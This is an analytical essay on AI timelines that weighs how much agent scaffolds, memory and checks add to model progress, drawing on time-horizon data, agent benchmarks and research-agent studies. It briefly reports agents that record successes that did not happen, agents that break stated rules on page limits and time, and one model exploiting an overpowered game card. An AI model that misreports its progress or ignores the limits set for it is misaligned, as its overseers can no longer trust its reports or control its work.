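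When Metavert read METR's data file of horizons in October, the file had no entries after 8 May 2026. There is no 80% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol or any leading model released since, so the most recent evidence on this kind of reliability is about models from the spring.

### How long the last part takes

People who think unreliability is temporary can point out that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. METR's original paper reported doubling times of 204 and 207 days. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview about 14 months later. At METR's current doubling time of about 129 days, the ratios in the table imply that the 80% horizon reaches a given length 9 to 14 months after the 50% horizon does.

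Some of that growth may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can move a horizon from one end of that range to the other. They think going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) also reports that a change to its tasks in between raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% on its own. But the latest 80% horizons are well beyond 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of the shorter tasks can't explain all of the growth.

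Those who expect a longer delay reply that 80% reliability is not good enough for much valuable work. Ord originally calculated that each extra nine of reliability takes about two more years if horizons double every seven months. Faster doubling shortens this to about 14 months, but it is two years again if Hamilton's curve is right. The 80% horizon isn't catching up with the 50% horizon either. The ratio between them was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it is no higher for any of the six later models.

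METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

Both sides can accept these figures and still disagree about how much a scaffold can improve reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and is equally likely to fail at any moment, it completes ten minutes of work without a mistake 99% of the time. An eight-hour day contains 48 such pieces, so the agent gets through the day without a mistake about 62% of the time. If a check on each piece catches 80% of the errors and the agent gets one retry, the chance of finishing the day without an uncorrected mistake rises to 90%. Programmers can often build such a check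 from existing tests. In work without tests, developers would first have to find another way to check the agent's work every ten minutes.

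## Memory, tool use and work that is hard to specify

An agent that gets through a whole day without a mistake may still be no better at its job the next morning, whereas a new employee usually is. The most common version of the shortfall claim is now that scaffolds alone can't turn current models into employees, because a person improves over months of practice while a model with a file of notes doesn't. Many people who expect longer timelines now rely on this argument because models have got past most of the reasoning puzzles that sceptics used to cite.

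### Patel's saxophone student

Dwarkesh Patel made the argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking clips to post and drafting essays with him. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which are short and self-contained, with text as input and output. He complained that the models never got better, but didn't mind their starting level, which might be higher than an average person's on many tasks.

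Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play without ever having practised. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, but he thinks it is the only way users can teach a model anything.

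Models can learn within a session. When Patel rewrites a few bad paragraphs himself and shows the model the result, its next suggestions improve, but it loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. So he still pays a person to do the transcripts. Bricken had told him that even if AI progress stopped completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel expected that in that case less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

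Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person. He thought this ability would suddenly make AI much more valuable, because every copy of a model could share what the others had learned. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies would probably release an early version of it in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

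Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, gave a similar date that October on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said AGI was still a decade away and called the problems "tractable, but they're still difficult". "Tractable" suggests he expects years of hard work more than a wait for an unknown discovery, so his long timeline fits the lag claim at least as well as the shortfall claim.

Two people who replied to Patel's June essay disagreed about how different human learning is from a model's. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, gave even odds that AI would be able to learn from experience by the end of 2028. He expected AI programmers to be speeding up AI research by then, so an advance that seems likely to come in 2032 could arrive years earlier. In the scenario, companies start crudely, by fine-tuning a model on its recent work every week and later every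 day.

Ryan Greenblatt's timeline was close to Patel's, but he thought reinforcement learning could work much as people's learning does. In his view, people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Greenblatt saw both gaps as differences of degree and thought they were shrinking. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. Agents at the time did worse than people on programming tasks that took only three hours, which leaves little time to learn.

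If either reply is right, the fix would change the model's weights, so it wouldn't count as scaffolding by Egg Syntax's definition. Patel's claim about scaffolds could then be true even if his dates turned out too late.

### What each kind of memory loses

A scaffold does not change the model's weights, so an agent can use what it learned yesterday only if the scaffold puts it into the model's context. The context is far too small to hold everything. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for six months of full-time work, or about 1,040 hours, would hear about 9.4 million words, which is roughly 12 million tokens. GPT-5 can take 272,000 tokens as input, about 2% of that total, so the agent would have to know in advance which 2% would matter.

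Scaffolds deal with this in several ways, and many combine them.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The scaffold resends the whole history with every call | Details that the model fails to pick out of a long history |
| Compaction | The scaffold replaces old history with a summary | Details and reasons that didn't seem important at the time |
| Files | The agent writes notes and opens them when needed | Anything it didn't write down or doesn't think to look up |
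| Retrieval | Software searches a store of past text and adds the closest matches | Useful text that doesn't resemble the current problem |

Patel reported that when he and Claude Code had worked out a way to make a program run faster, Claude Code would often undo the change after a compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside programming, where less of what a worker knows is written down.

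Edward Yang, a software engineer who blogs as ezyang, explains in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* why this matters for forecasts. If someone asks for a simple calculator program, adding an automated test suite and a crash-reporting system would be absurd, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the company plans to release the program to the public. A senior engineer knows which case applies without being told because she knows the project's context.

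Yang sees three ways to give a model this knowledge. Someone can write it all into the prompt, but they have to do this again for every project. Or they can tell the model how to find things out for itself. These instructions are easier to reuse, but they help less the more general they are, and some of the information exists only in people's heads. Or the model can learn continually, by reading code, talking to colleagues and finishing projects. That would be slow even for a very capable model, because it would have to wait for a feature to be released before it could learn from the release.

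In January 2026 Yang therefore warned against assuming that METR's time horizons would stay on their trend. He expected a "phase transition" once good work needs more context than a scaffold can supply during the task. Such a break would be hard to detect with METR's tasks, because each one has to include enough information for an outsider to start work. Yang didn't say when the transition would come or at what task length, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

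### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a direct test of whether notes can replace practice. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had models play the opening of Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times in a row. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The models had the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their games would count and encouraged them to take notes.

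Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. They stayed far below the expert score of 20 out of 21, which comes from a single experienced player. Recent models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models' main mistake was a basic one, taking too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1, which allows fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives and left dangerous creatures alone. The models also experimented very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest, but every model used a single type in at least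 half of its practice games.

The scaffold stored the notes, so the problem was either what the models wrote or how they used it. To find out which, Epoch gave the models a strategy guide with everything an experienced player could think of. They completed 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, which Epoch considered a modest gain. The gain was larger when Epoch later rewrote the guide as more specific step-by-step instructions. Models can therefore use good notes to some extent, but they didn't write such notes from their own games. The model is more likely than the scaffold to be the cause, because a scaffold can't store a lesson until the model has learned it. In informal trials, Claude Code, Codex and code execution made no significant difference.

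The result didn't hold for long. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. The card database was available from the start, so Astra may have found the card by reading instead of by practising. A few months earlier, models could also barely win Slay the Spire, another card game, but by then they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. That improvement came from newer models, though, rather than from one model getting better as it played.

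For many jobs, a new model that already has the skill is as useful to an employer as an old one that could learn it. Patel's point is strongest for knowledge that exists in only one workplace, such as what his listeners like, because no AI company trains its models on it.

Some people think longer contexts and better notes will be enough even for that. Greenblatt thought it very plausible that models would get better at learning on the job mainly by learning better within their context. The best evidence for this is on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed, so it can learn quickly from a little experience. It also did much better on these puzzles when the scaffold used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which suggests that memory software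 can still matter a lot for a leading model. But these puzzles are short compared with six months in a job, and nobody has published a similar test over months.

### A record that another agent checks

Scaffolds have done better at helping an agent keep track of a single long job. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that has three agents take turns and keeps the state of the task outside the model's working context.

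- The manager keeps a record of what the task requires, what exists so far and what remains. It can't see or touch the computer. In each round, it sets one small job and says what would count as finishing it.
- The executor starts with an empty context, receives the record and the job, and does the work. The scaffold then throws away its history.
- The auditor inspects the files and screens without changing them and reports what is really there. The manager marks an item as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

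The executor's claim to have finished therefore never enters the record on its own. This prevents a common failure of ordinary notes, in which an agent records a success that didn't happen and then builds on it.

| Test | Model | Ordinary setup | With the audited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, all 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
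| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

WeaveBench is the cleanest comparison, because the model and the inner scaffold (Claude Code) are the same in both columns. Its 114 tasks mix clicking through programs with typing commands. In one task, a dialog box stopped responding. The ordinary agent noticed this but went back to the box for more than 400 steps. With the audited record, later executors read that the box had failed and what evidence was still missing, and went to collect that evidence.

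The OSWorld rows are weaker evidence. The new scaffold could use a command line as well as the screen, while the baseline runs mainly used the screen, so better tools may explain part of the gain. The Opus row also amounts to only seven tasks in one setup and twelve in the other.

On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, the record more than tripled token use for Qwen, the weaker model, but cut it by a third for Opus 4.7, probably because Opus needed fewer repeated rounds. Opus's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, so the scaffold can help stronger models too.

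Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and some losses, where a task depended mostly on one ability such as mathematics or algorithm design. An auditor can reject a wrong proof, but it can't give the executor the ability to prove the theorem. The record also covers only one task, so it helps an agent finish that task but doesn't make the agent better at similar tasks later.

### Ordinary work on a computer

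Patel gave the example of doing taxes in reply to Douglas and Bricken, who in mid-2025 expected reliable agents for this kind of computer work by the end of 2026. He doubted it for three reasons. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows down training. Unlike with text, there is no huge stock of recorded computer use to learn from. Even simple ideas, such as the training behind o1, can take years to get working.

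*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test by XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains much the same kind of work. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's rules in a PDF, matches receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, and finds the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should include. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

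In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task. With partial credit, it scored 54.8%. The gap is wide because each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% in partial credit but hasn't completed the task. An expense claim with one wrong account code may be sent back.

OpenAI has since reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include partial credit, so they are comparable to Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%. They show substantial progress in three months, but they don't measure how many tasks Astra finished.

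Longer tasks were harder, as time horizons would lead us to expect. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard.

The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. They failed in other ways, and the likelier cause differs between them.

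| Failure | Example | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too late | A pop-up moves while the agent thinks, so it clicks where the close button used to be | Both: the scaffold supplies only occasional screenshots, and the model is slow |
| Losing early information | Exact expense details disappear before the agent fills in the form | Scaffold |
| Ignoring new information | A message changes the budget, but the agent carries on with the old one | Model, though a scaffold could force it to look again |
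| Guessing | The agent submits an incomplete visa application instead of asking for the missing evidence | Model |
| Weak grasp of the material | A 3D part looks right but has the wrong dimensions | Model |

Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and fixing them. The gains from the audited record suggest that the scaffold accounts for a good part of the gap between partial and full completion. Even with that scaffold, Opus 4.7 failed to complete about two-thirds of the tasks it tried.

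### Two unpublished research papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that, unlike an expense claim, has no correct answer. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

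An agent had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 to spend on model calls and further credit for running experiments. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

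The research itself was poor. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' early ones, but gave them up after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The scaffold did include a check. A separate agent reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and in fifteen rounds it never accepted one. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying another approach. In terms of the retry formula, the check caught the errors and the retries failed, so a better check alone wouldn't have saved the papers. (We can't be sure how good the check was, since it might have rejected excellent papers too.)

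The model is therefore the more likely cause of the bad research decisions. The agents could have started fresh helpers that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of the same failures, although this agent found a realistic dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after some trial runs, with little success.

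The scaffold is more likely to be the cause of another failure, in which the agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time early on but later broke them. The paper attributes this to compaction. A few lines of ordinary software could count the pages and reject a paper that was over the limit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The bug in OpenClaw wiped the agent's context 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had said that scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. Anthropic restricts Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so its strongest model wasn't part of the test. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, an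 earlier agent the team ran with Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold had built and released an iPhone app by itself, so the setup could support long work when the goal was clear.

A much larger study of scientific agents, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in more than 25,000 runs across eight fields. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

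Another experiment tested an extreme kind of memory. Before a run, the agent was given part of the record of an earlier successful run on the same problem, including its tool calls, results and reasoning. For tasks with a known procedure, such as fitting a model to predict a property of a material, one or two steps of the record were enough to improve the result. For tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown compound, the record helped only when it was nearly complete.

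In their statistical model, the reasoning ability of the language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the problem. The 1.5% figure is weak evidence about scaffolds in general, though, because they compared only two simple ones. The three language models they tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also well behind those of late 2026. The experiment with earlier records is better evidence for their conclusion, but it also needs to be repeated with current models.

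### What companies report

Reports from companies that use agents cover far more work than any of these tests, but they give less evidence about causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports figures that OpenAI gave in September 2026 for its own research agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene. The tasks that needed intervention don't show that an agent can work alone for that long.

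A person might intervene because the model showed bad judgement, the scaffold left a tool stuck, or whoever set the task didn't make its purpose clear. Slow adoption is a less plausible explanation for these interventions at OpenAI than almost anywhere else, because OpenAI builds its own models and scaffolds and its staff know them well. Going by the research experiments, the biggest reason is probably the model's judgement.

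For ordinary companies, the organisation matters more. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as before. The two figures cover different groups, so we can't subtract one from the other, but use clearly grew faster than reported effects on earnings.

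The most likely reason is that a company has to change its procedures, permissions and jobs before an agent's work saves it money, and that takes longer than installing the software. Patel rejects this kind of explanation and thinks large companies haven't transformed their work because getting humanlike labour out of the models is hard, not because managers are too set in their ways. The survey results fit both views, because a firm whose agents never learn its business and a firm that hasn't reorganised would both report no effect.

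Yang's article suggests that the two problems can make each other worse. A newly hired senior engineer spends her first weeks reading documents, asking questions and doing small jobs to learn how the company works. Most users would find it odd if a coding agent began by asking about other teams and the company's priorities for the next six months, so even an agent that could learn a business this way will not do so until people let it.

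## How the pace of scaffolding changes a forecast

If agents still lack memory, judgement or good checks, the number of years this adds to a timeline depends mostly on whether better models can make up for the missing software. If they can, even a long wait for good scaffolds may add only about a year. If they can't, the timeline lengthens by the whole wait. Nobody knows how long the wait will be if the missing piece is a discovery.

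### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a scaffold with a better model, we need to measure both in the same unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses training compute. It defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 50% alone and 60% in a scaffold, and developers would need five times the compute to train a similar model that scores 60% alone. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

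Davidson and colleagues based their figure for an agent scaffold on LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which treats a task as a tree of possible actions. The model proposes several next steps, tries them, rates the results and reflects on what went wrong, and the software then explores the best branches further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so they put the gain from LATS as equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute.

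LATS takes a lot of compute to run. It tries five steps at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each step, which makes up to 80 calls in place of one. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 draft by Lifland, Becker and Campos that extends this work, reports that LATS's creators put the figure at about 168. The draft also lists four published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 in LATS scored 86.9%, which is clearly above three of those scores and about equal to the fourth.

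The gain also varies a lot between tests. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from LATS at a factor of about 400, though they had only two data points and called the estimate very uncertain. A high figure can mean that the scaffold is good, or that extra training does little for that kind of task.

The measured gain also depends on the models tested. Step-by-step prompting had a gain of about 9 on some tests in the original experiments, but Lifland and colleagues cite later gains of around 1.5 on several tasks. The earlier models were undertrained for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

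### How long models need to make up a missing gain

Suppose a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of C doesn't arrive, and models have to supply the improvement themselves. If effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. Models have made up the missing gain when g^t = C, so the delay in years is

t = ln C / ln g.

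Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, so g is 15. If the missing scaffold was worth a factor of 10, the delay is 2.30 / 2.71, or about 0.85 years. The table shows the delay for other invented inputs.

| What keeps growing | C = 3 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms (g = 15) | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Compute only (g = 5) | 8 months | 17 months | 34 months |
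| Algorithms only (g = 3) | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |

Gundlach and colleagues used the same arithmetic when they valued a hundredfold saving in running costs at two years of progress.

Under the lag claim, a late scaffold pushes the forecast back by the length of its delay or by the time models need to make up the gain, whichever is shorter. A scaffold that gives a tenfold gain pushes the forecast back three months if it arrives three months late, but only ten months if it arrives four years late, because models make up the gain in ten months. Late scaffolds matter much more if model progress also slows. If only algorithms improve, the same four-year delay pushes the forecast back 25 months.

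All of this assumes that compute can replace the scaffold, and for some parts of a scaffold it can't. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents because the measure has no meaning when a model can't do the agent's tasks at all without the scaffold. Lifland and colleagues similarly thought it would be very hard for a future GPT-6 without internet access to beat GPT-4 with it on tasks that require acting online.

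If more compute can't make up for a missing scaffold, a four-year delay in building the scaffold pushes the forecast date back by four years. The basic loop and tools already exist for programming, so this is mainly a concern for other work. For example, an agent that runs an accounts department may need connections to old systems, permission to make payments and a way to check its entries, none of which a larger model provides.

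Compute can also fail to substitute for a new training method. After o3's success on Chollet's puzzles, ARC Prize wrote that nobody could have got such results by giving GPT-4 more compute. The improvement needed a new way of training. The formula treats such advances as part of steady growth in g, but they come in jumps, so the wait in any one case could be much shorter or longer than ten months.

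C is also easy to overestimate, because the gain from a scaffold used alone may overlap with gains from other techniques. Lifland and colleagues estimated the gains available from five kinds of technique by October 2023.

| Kind of technique | Estimated gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Better data for fine-tuning | 169 |
| Choosing among several answers | 161 |
| Prompting | 45 |
| Scaffolds | 44 |
| Tools | 16 |

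The five gains multiply to about 860 million, which is implausibly large. Lifland and colleagues therefore counted the largest gain in full, raised the second largest to the power of 0.6, the third to the power of 0.6², and so on. Their formula gives a total gain of about 45,000 with scaffolds and 26,000 without them. By this formula, scaffolds give a 44-fold gain to someone who uses nothing else, but only about a 1.8-fold gain to someone who already uses the other four.

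With g at 15, a missing factor of 44 takes 17 months to make up, and a missing factor of 1.8 takes less than three months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.6 is a guess, and they considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. In one experiment, two scaffolds that they had expected to overlap surprised them by combining almost perfectly.

### Doubling times and the plateau claim

If scaffolding fails to deliver an expected gain of fixed size, the forecast date moves later once. The delay keeps growing if scaffolding stops improving, because progress is then slower in every year that follows. Anyone who forecasts by extending METR's time-horizon trend needs to know how much of it came from scaffolds.

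Some of it did. METR explains that it tries each new model on a small practice set of tasks, chooses a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and adjusts it to fix spurious failures before the real test. Each point on the chart therefore measures a model in the scaffold METR chose for it. Someone who extends the line already assumes that scaffolds will go on improving as they have, and would count that progress twice by moving the date earlier for better scaffolds. (Critics and defenders of Aschenbrenner's forecast had the same dispute in 2024.)

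People who expect scaffolding to lag can make the same mistake in the other direction. The trend already includes past delays, such as the slow start of 2023, as well as past progress. To justify a later date, they have to argue either that scaffolds will arrive more slowly than they have so far or, more convincingly, that ordinary work needs scaffolds that METR's tidy programming tasks didn't.

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The last column of this table uses the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) to calculate how long it would take to go from an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours to one with a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month.

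| Start of the trend | Doubling time | From 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 24 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |

METR corrected an error in its method that March, and its current estimate of the doubling time is about 129 days. The choice of starting year changes the forecast by up to 13 months, more than the ten months the formula gives for losing a scaffold worth a factor of 10.

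If models improve by a factor of 15 a year and better scaffolds add another factor of 2, the total is a factor of 30, and scaffolds supply ln 2 / ln 30, or about 20%, of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If scaffolds then stopped improving, only the remaining 80% of that growth would continue. Each doubling would take 1.26 times as long, so a doubling time of 129 days would become 162 days.

A plateau in scaffolds would be hard to detect. In one year, horizons would grow 4.8-fold instead of 7.1-fold, but METR's range for a single model can be wider than that difference. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Faster progress in training could also hide the plateau completely. METR says it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, but it has added no new model to the chart since May 2026.

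The 20% in this example may well be too high for METR's trend. METR's bare loop did about as well as Claude Code with the same model, so elaborate scaffolds have probably contributed little to the recent part of the trend. If so, a plateau in scaffolding would barely slow the trend, and counting scaffolds twice would be a small error. Scaffolds probably contribute more to records on public leaderboards, where developers spend months tuning them to one test.

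Gundlach and colleagues write that if there is little room to improve on today's scaffold designs, gains might come quickly while everyone adopts the best ones and then plateau. They think it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important as they are now or become more important.

### When the forecast depends on a discovery

The delay formula doesn't apply to the shortfall claim, because g measures progress along a path that, on this view, doesn't lead to human-level AI. A forecaster can instead split the forecast into two cases, weight each by its probability and add the results.

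Suppose there is a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2030 if language models in scaffolds are enough, and a 10% chance if they aren't. These numbers are invented. Someone who is 95% sure that scaffolded models are enough gets

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5%.

Someone who is only 60% sure gets

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 10% = 40%.

The 95% matches the view of the reader who saw no good reason to put the chance of scaffolds failing above 5%. Egg Syntax later gave language models an 80% chance of eventually doing most cognitive tasks as well as most people. If we use that figure instead, the total is 50%.

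The same loss of confidence that cuts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 by less than a third more than doubles the chance that it comes after 2040. Suppose the chance by 2040 is 90% if scaffolded models are enough and 45% if they aren't. Lowering the probability that they are enough from 95% to 60% then raises the chance of arrival after 2040 from 12% to 28%.

The forecast also depends on how soon a discovery might come. Someone who thinks researchers would find the missing piece quickly might put the chance by 2030 at 40% even if scaffolded models aren't enough. The same loss of confidence then lowers their total only from 59% to 52%. Two people can therefore agree that language models lack something essential and still have quite different timelines. Long chains of reasoning went from a research idea to a product in about two years, which supports the higher figure. The problem of learning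 on the job supports the lower one, since people have known about it for years and still disagree about how to solve it.

### Grading earlier forecasts

In 2024, Lifland and colleagues estimated how fast all gains made after training were growing, counting scaffolds as one of five kinds. In their best-fitting line, the compute-equivalent gain grew by one order of magnitude, or tenfold, per year. Other assumptions about how techniques combine gave 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude per year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and expected diminishing returns on any one model.

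This describes a past trend and makes no dated prediction, so we can't mark it right or wrong. If the trend had continued from October 2023 to October 2026, techniques invented in those three years would improve a 2023 model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. To test that, somebody would have to keep working on one old model for years. Hardly anyone does because, as Aaron Scher explains, companies replace their flagship models every few months, and there is little point in perfecting the software around a model that is about to be obsolete. For the same reason, C has not been measured for current scaffolds.

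*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes predictions that are easier to check. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. It makes separate predictions for low and high elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation predictions are based on a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation predictions are based on the best public results from any scaffold.

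For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the forecast was 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. The forecast date for reaching 90% was around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and January 2028 with the simple one, so in the forecast, good scaffolds were worth almost two years of model progress. On Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because developers had put much less work into scaffolds for that test.

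The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too high. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, the best score for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months before the forecast date, is 77.6%. The record may be higher, but faulty tests would have limited an agent that didn't cheat to about 84%.

The low forecast for spring 2026 was roughly 60%, which was much too low. In the AHE experiments that spring, GPT-5.4 scored 75.2% in a scaffold whose only tool ran commands. The predicted gap between simple and excellent scaffolds was 33 points, but the actual gap seems to be a few points.

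Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models like o1 might progress faster than their forecast, because most of their data came from models that didn't reason at length before answering. GPT-5.4 has that kind of reasoning built in, so it gets much more out of a simple scaffold than the models they tested.

Egg Syntax's predictions went wrong for a similar reason. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave a 60% chance that scaffolds would "help a lot" and let models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation solve 85% of Chollet's original puzzles with Python and a simple loop. It gave a 75% chance for the following generation, such as GPT-6 and Claude 5. It defined a new generation as a jump in training compute roughly equal to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

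o3 passed 85% in December 2024, before GPT-5 or Claude 4 existed and without the Python loop. There are some qualifications. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's statement that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, and that the run which passed 85% used 172 times as much compute as a cheaper one. Even the cheaper run cost $27 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5.

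The 60% forecast was therefore right that AI would soon reach the threshold but wrong about how. The 75% forecast is hardly in doubt either, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the much newer ARC-AGI-3 in a standard scaffold. Pimpale et al. and Egg Syntax both expected scaffolds to produce an improvement that came mostly from training. Their errors suggest that forecasters should be careful about adding time for missing scaffolds on tasks that a program can grade, but they provide little evidence about other work.

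### How current timelines treat scaffolds

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, considers METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, so its forecasts account for scaffolding mainly through that trend. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 4 months and Eli Lifland used 4.5. They had shortened their doubling times partly because METR's new version of the trend was faster and recent models had stayed on it.

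Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an AI needs to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Better scaffolds could also affect this judgement of how much ability the job requires. If scaffolds can divide a year-long project into pieces and check each one, agents may not need a one-year horizon.

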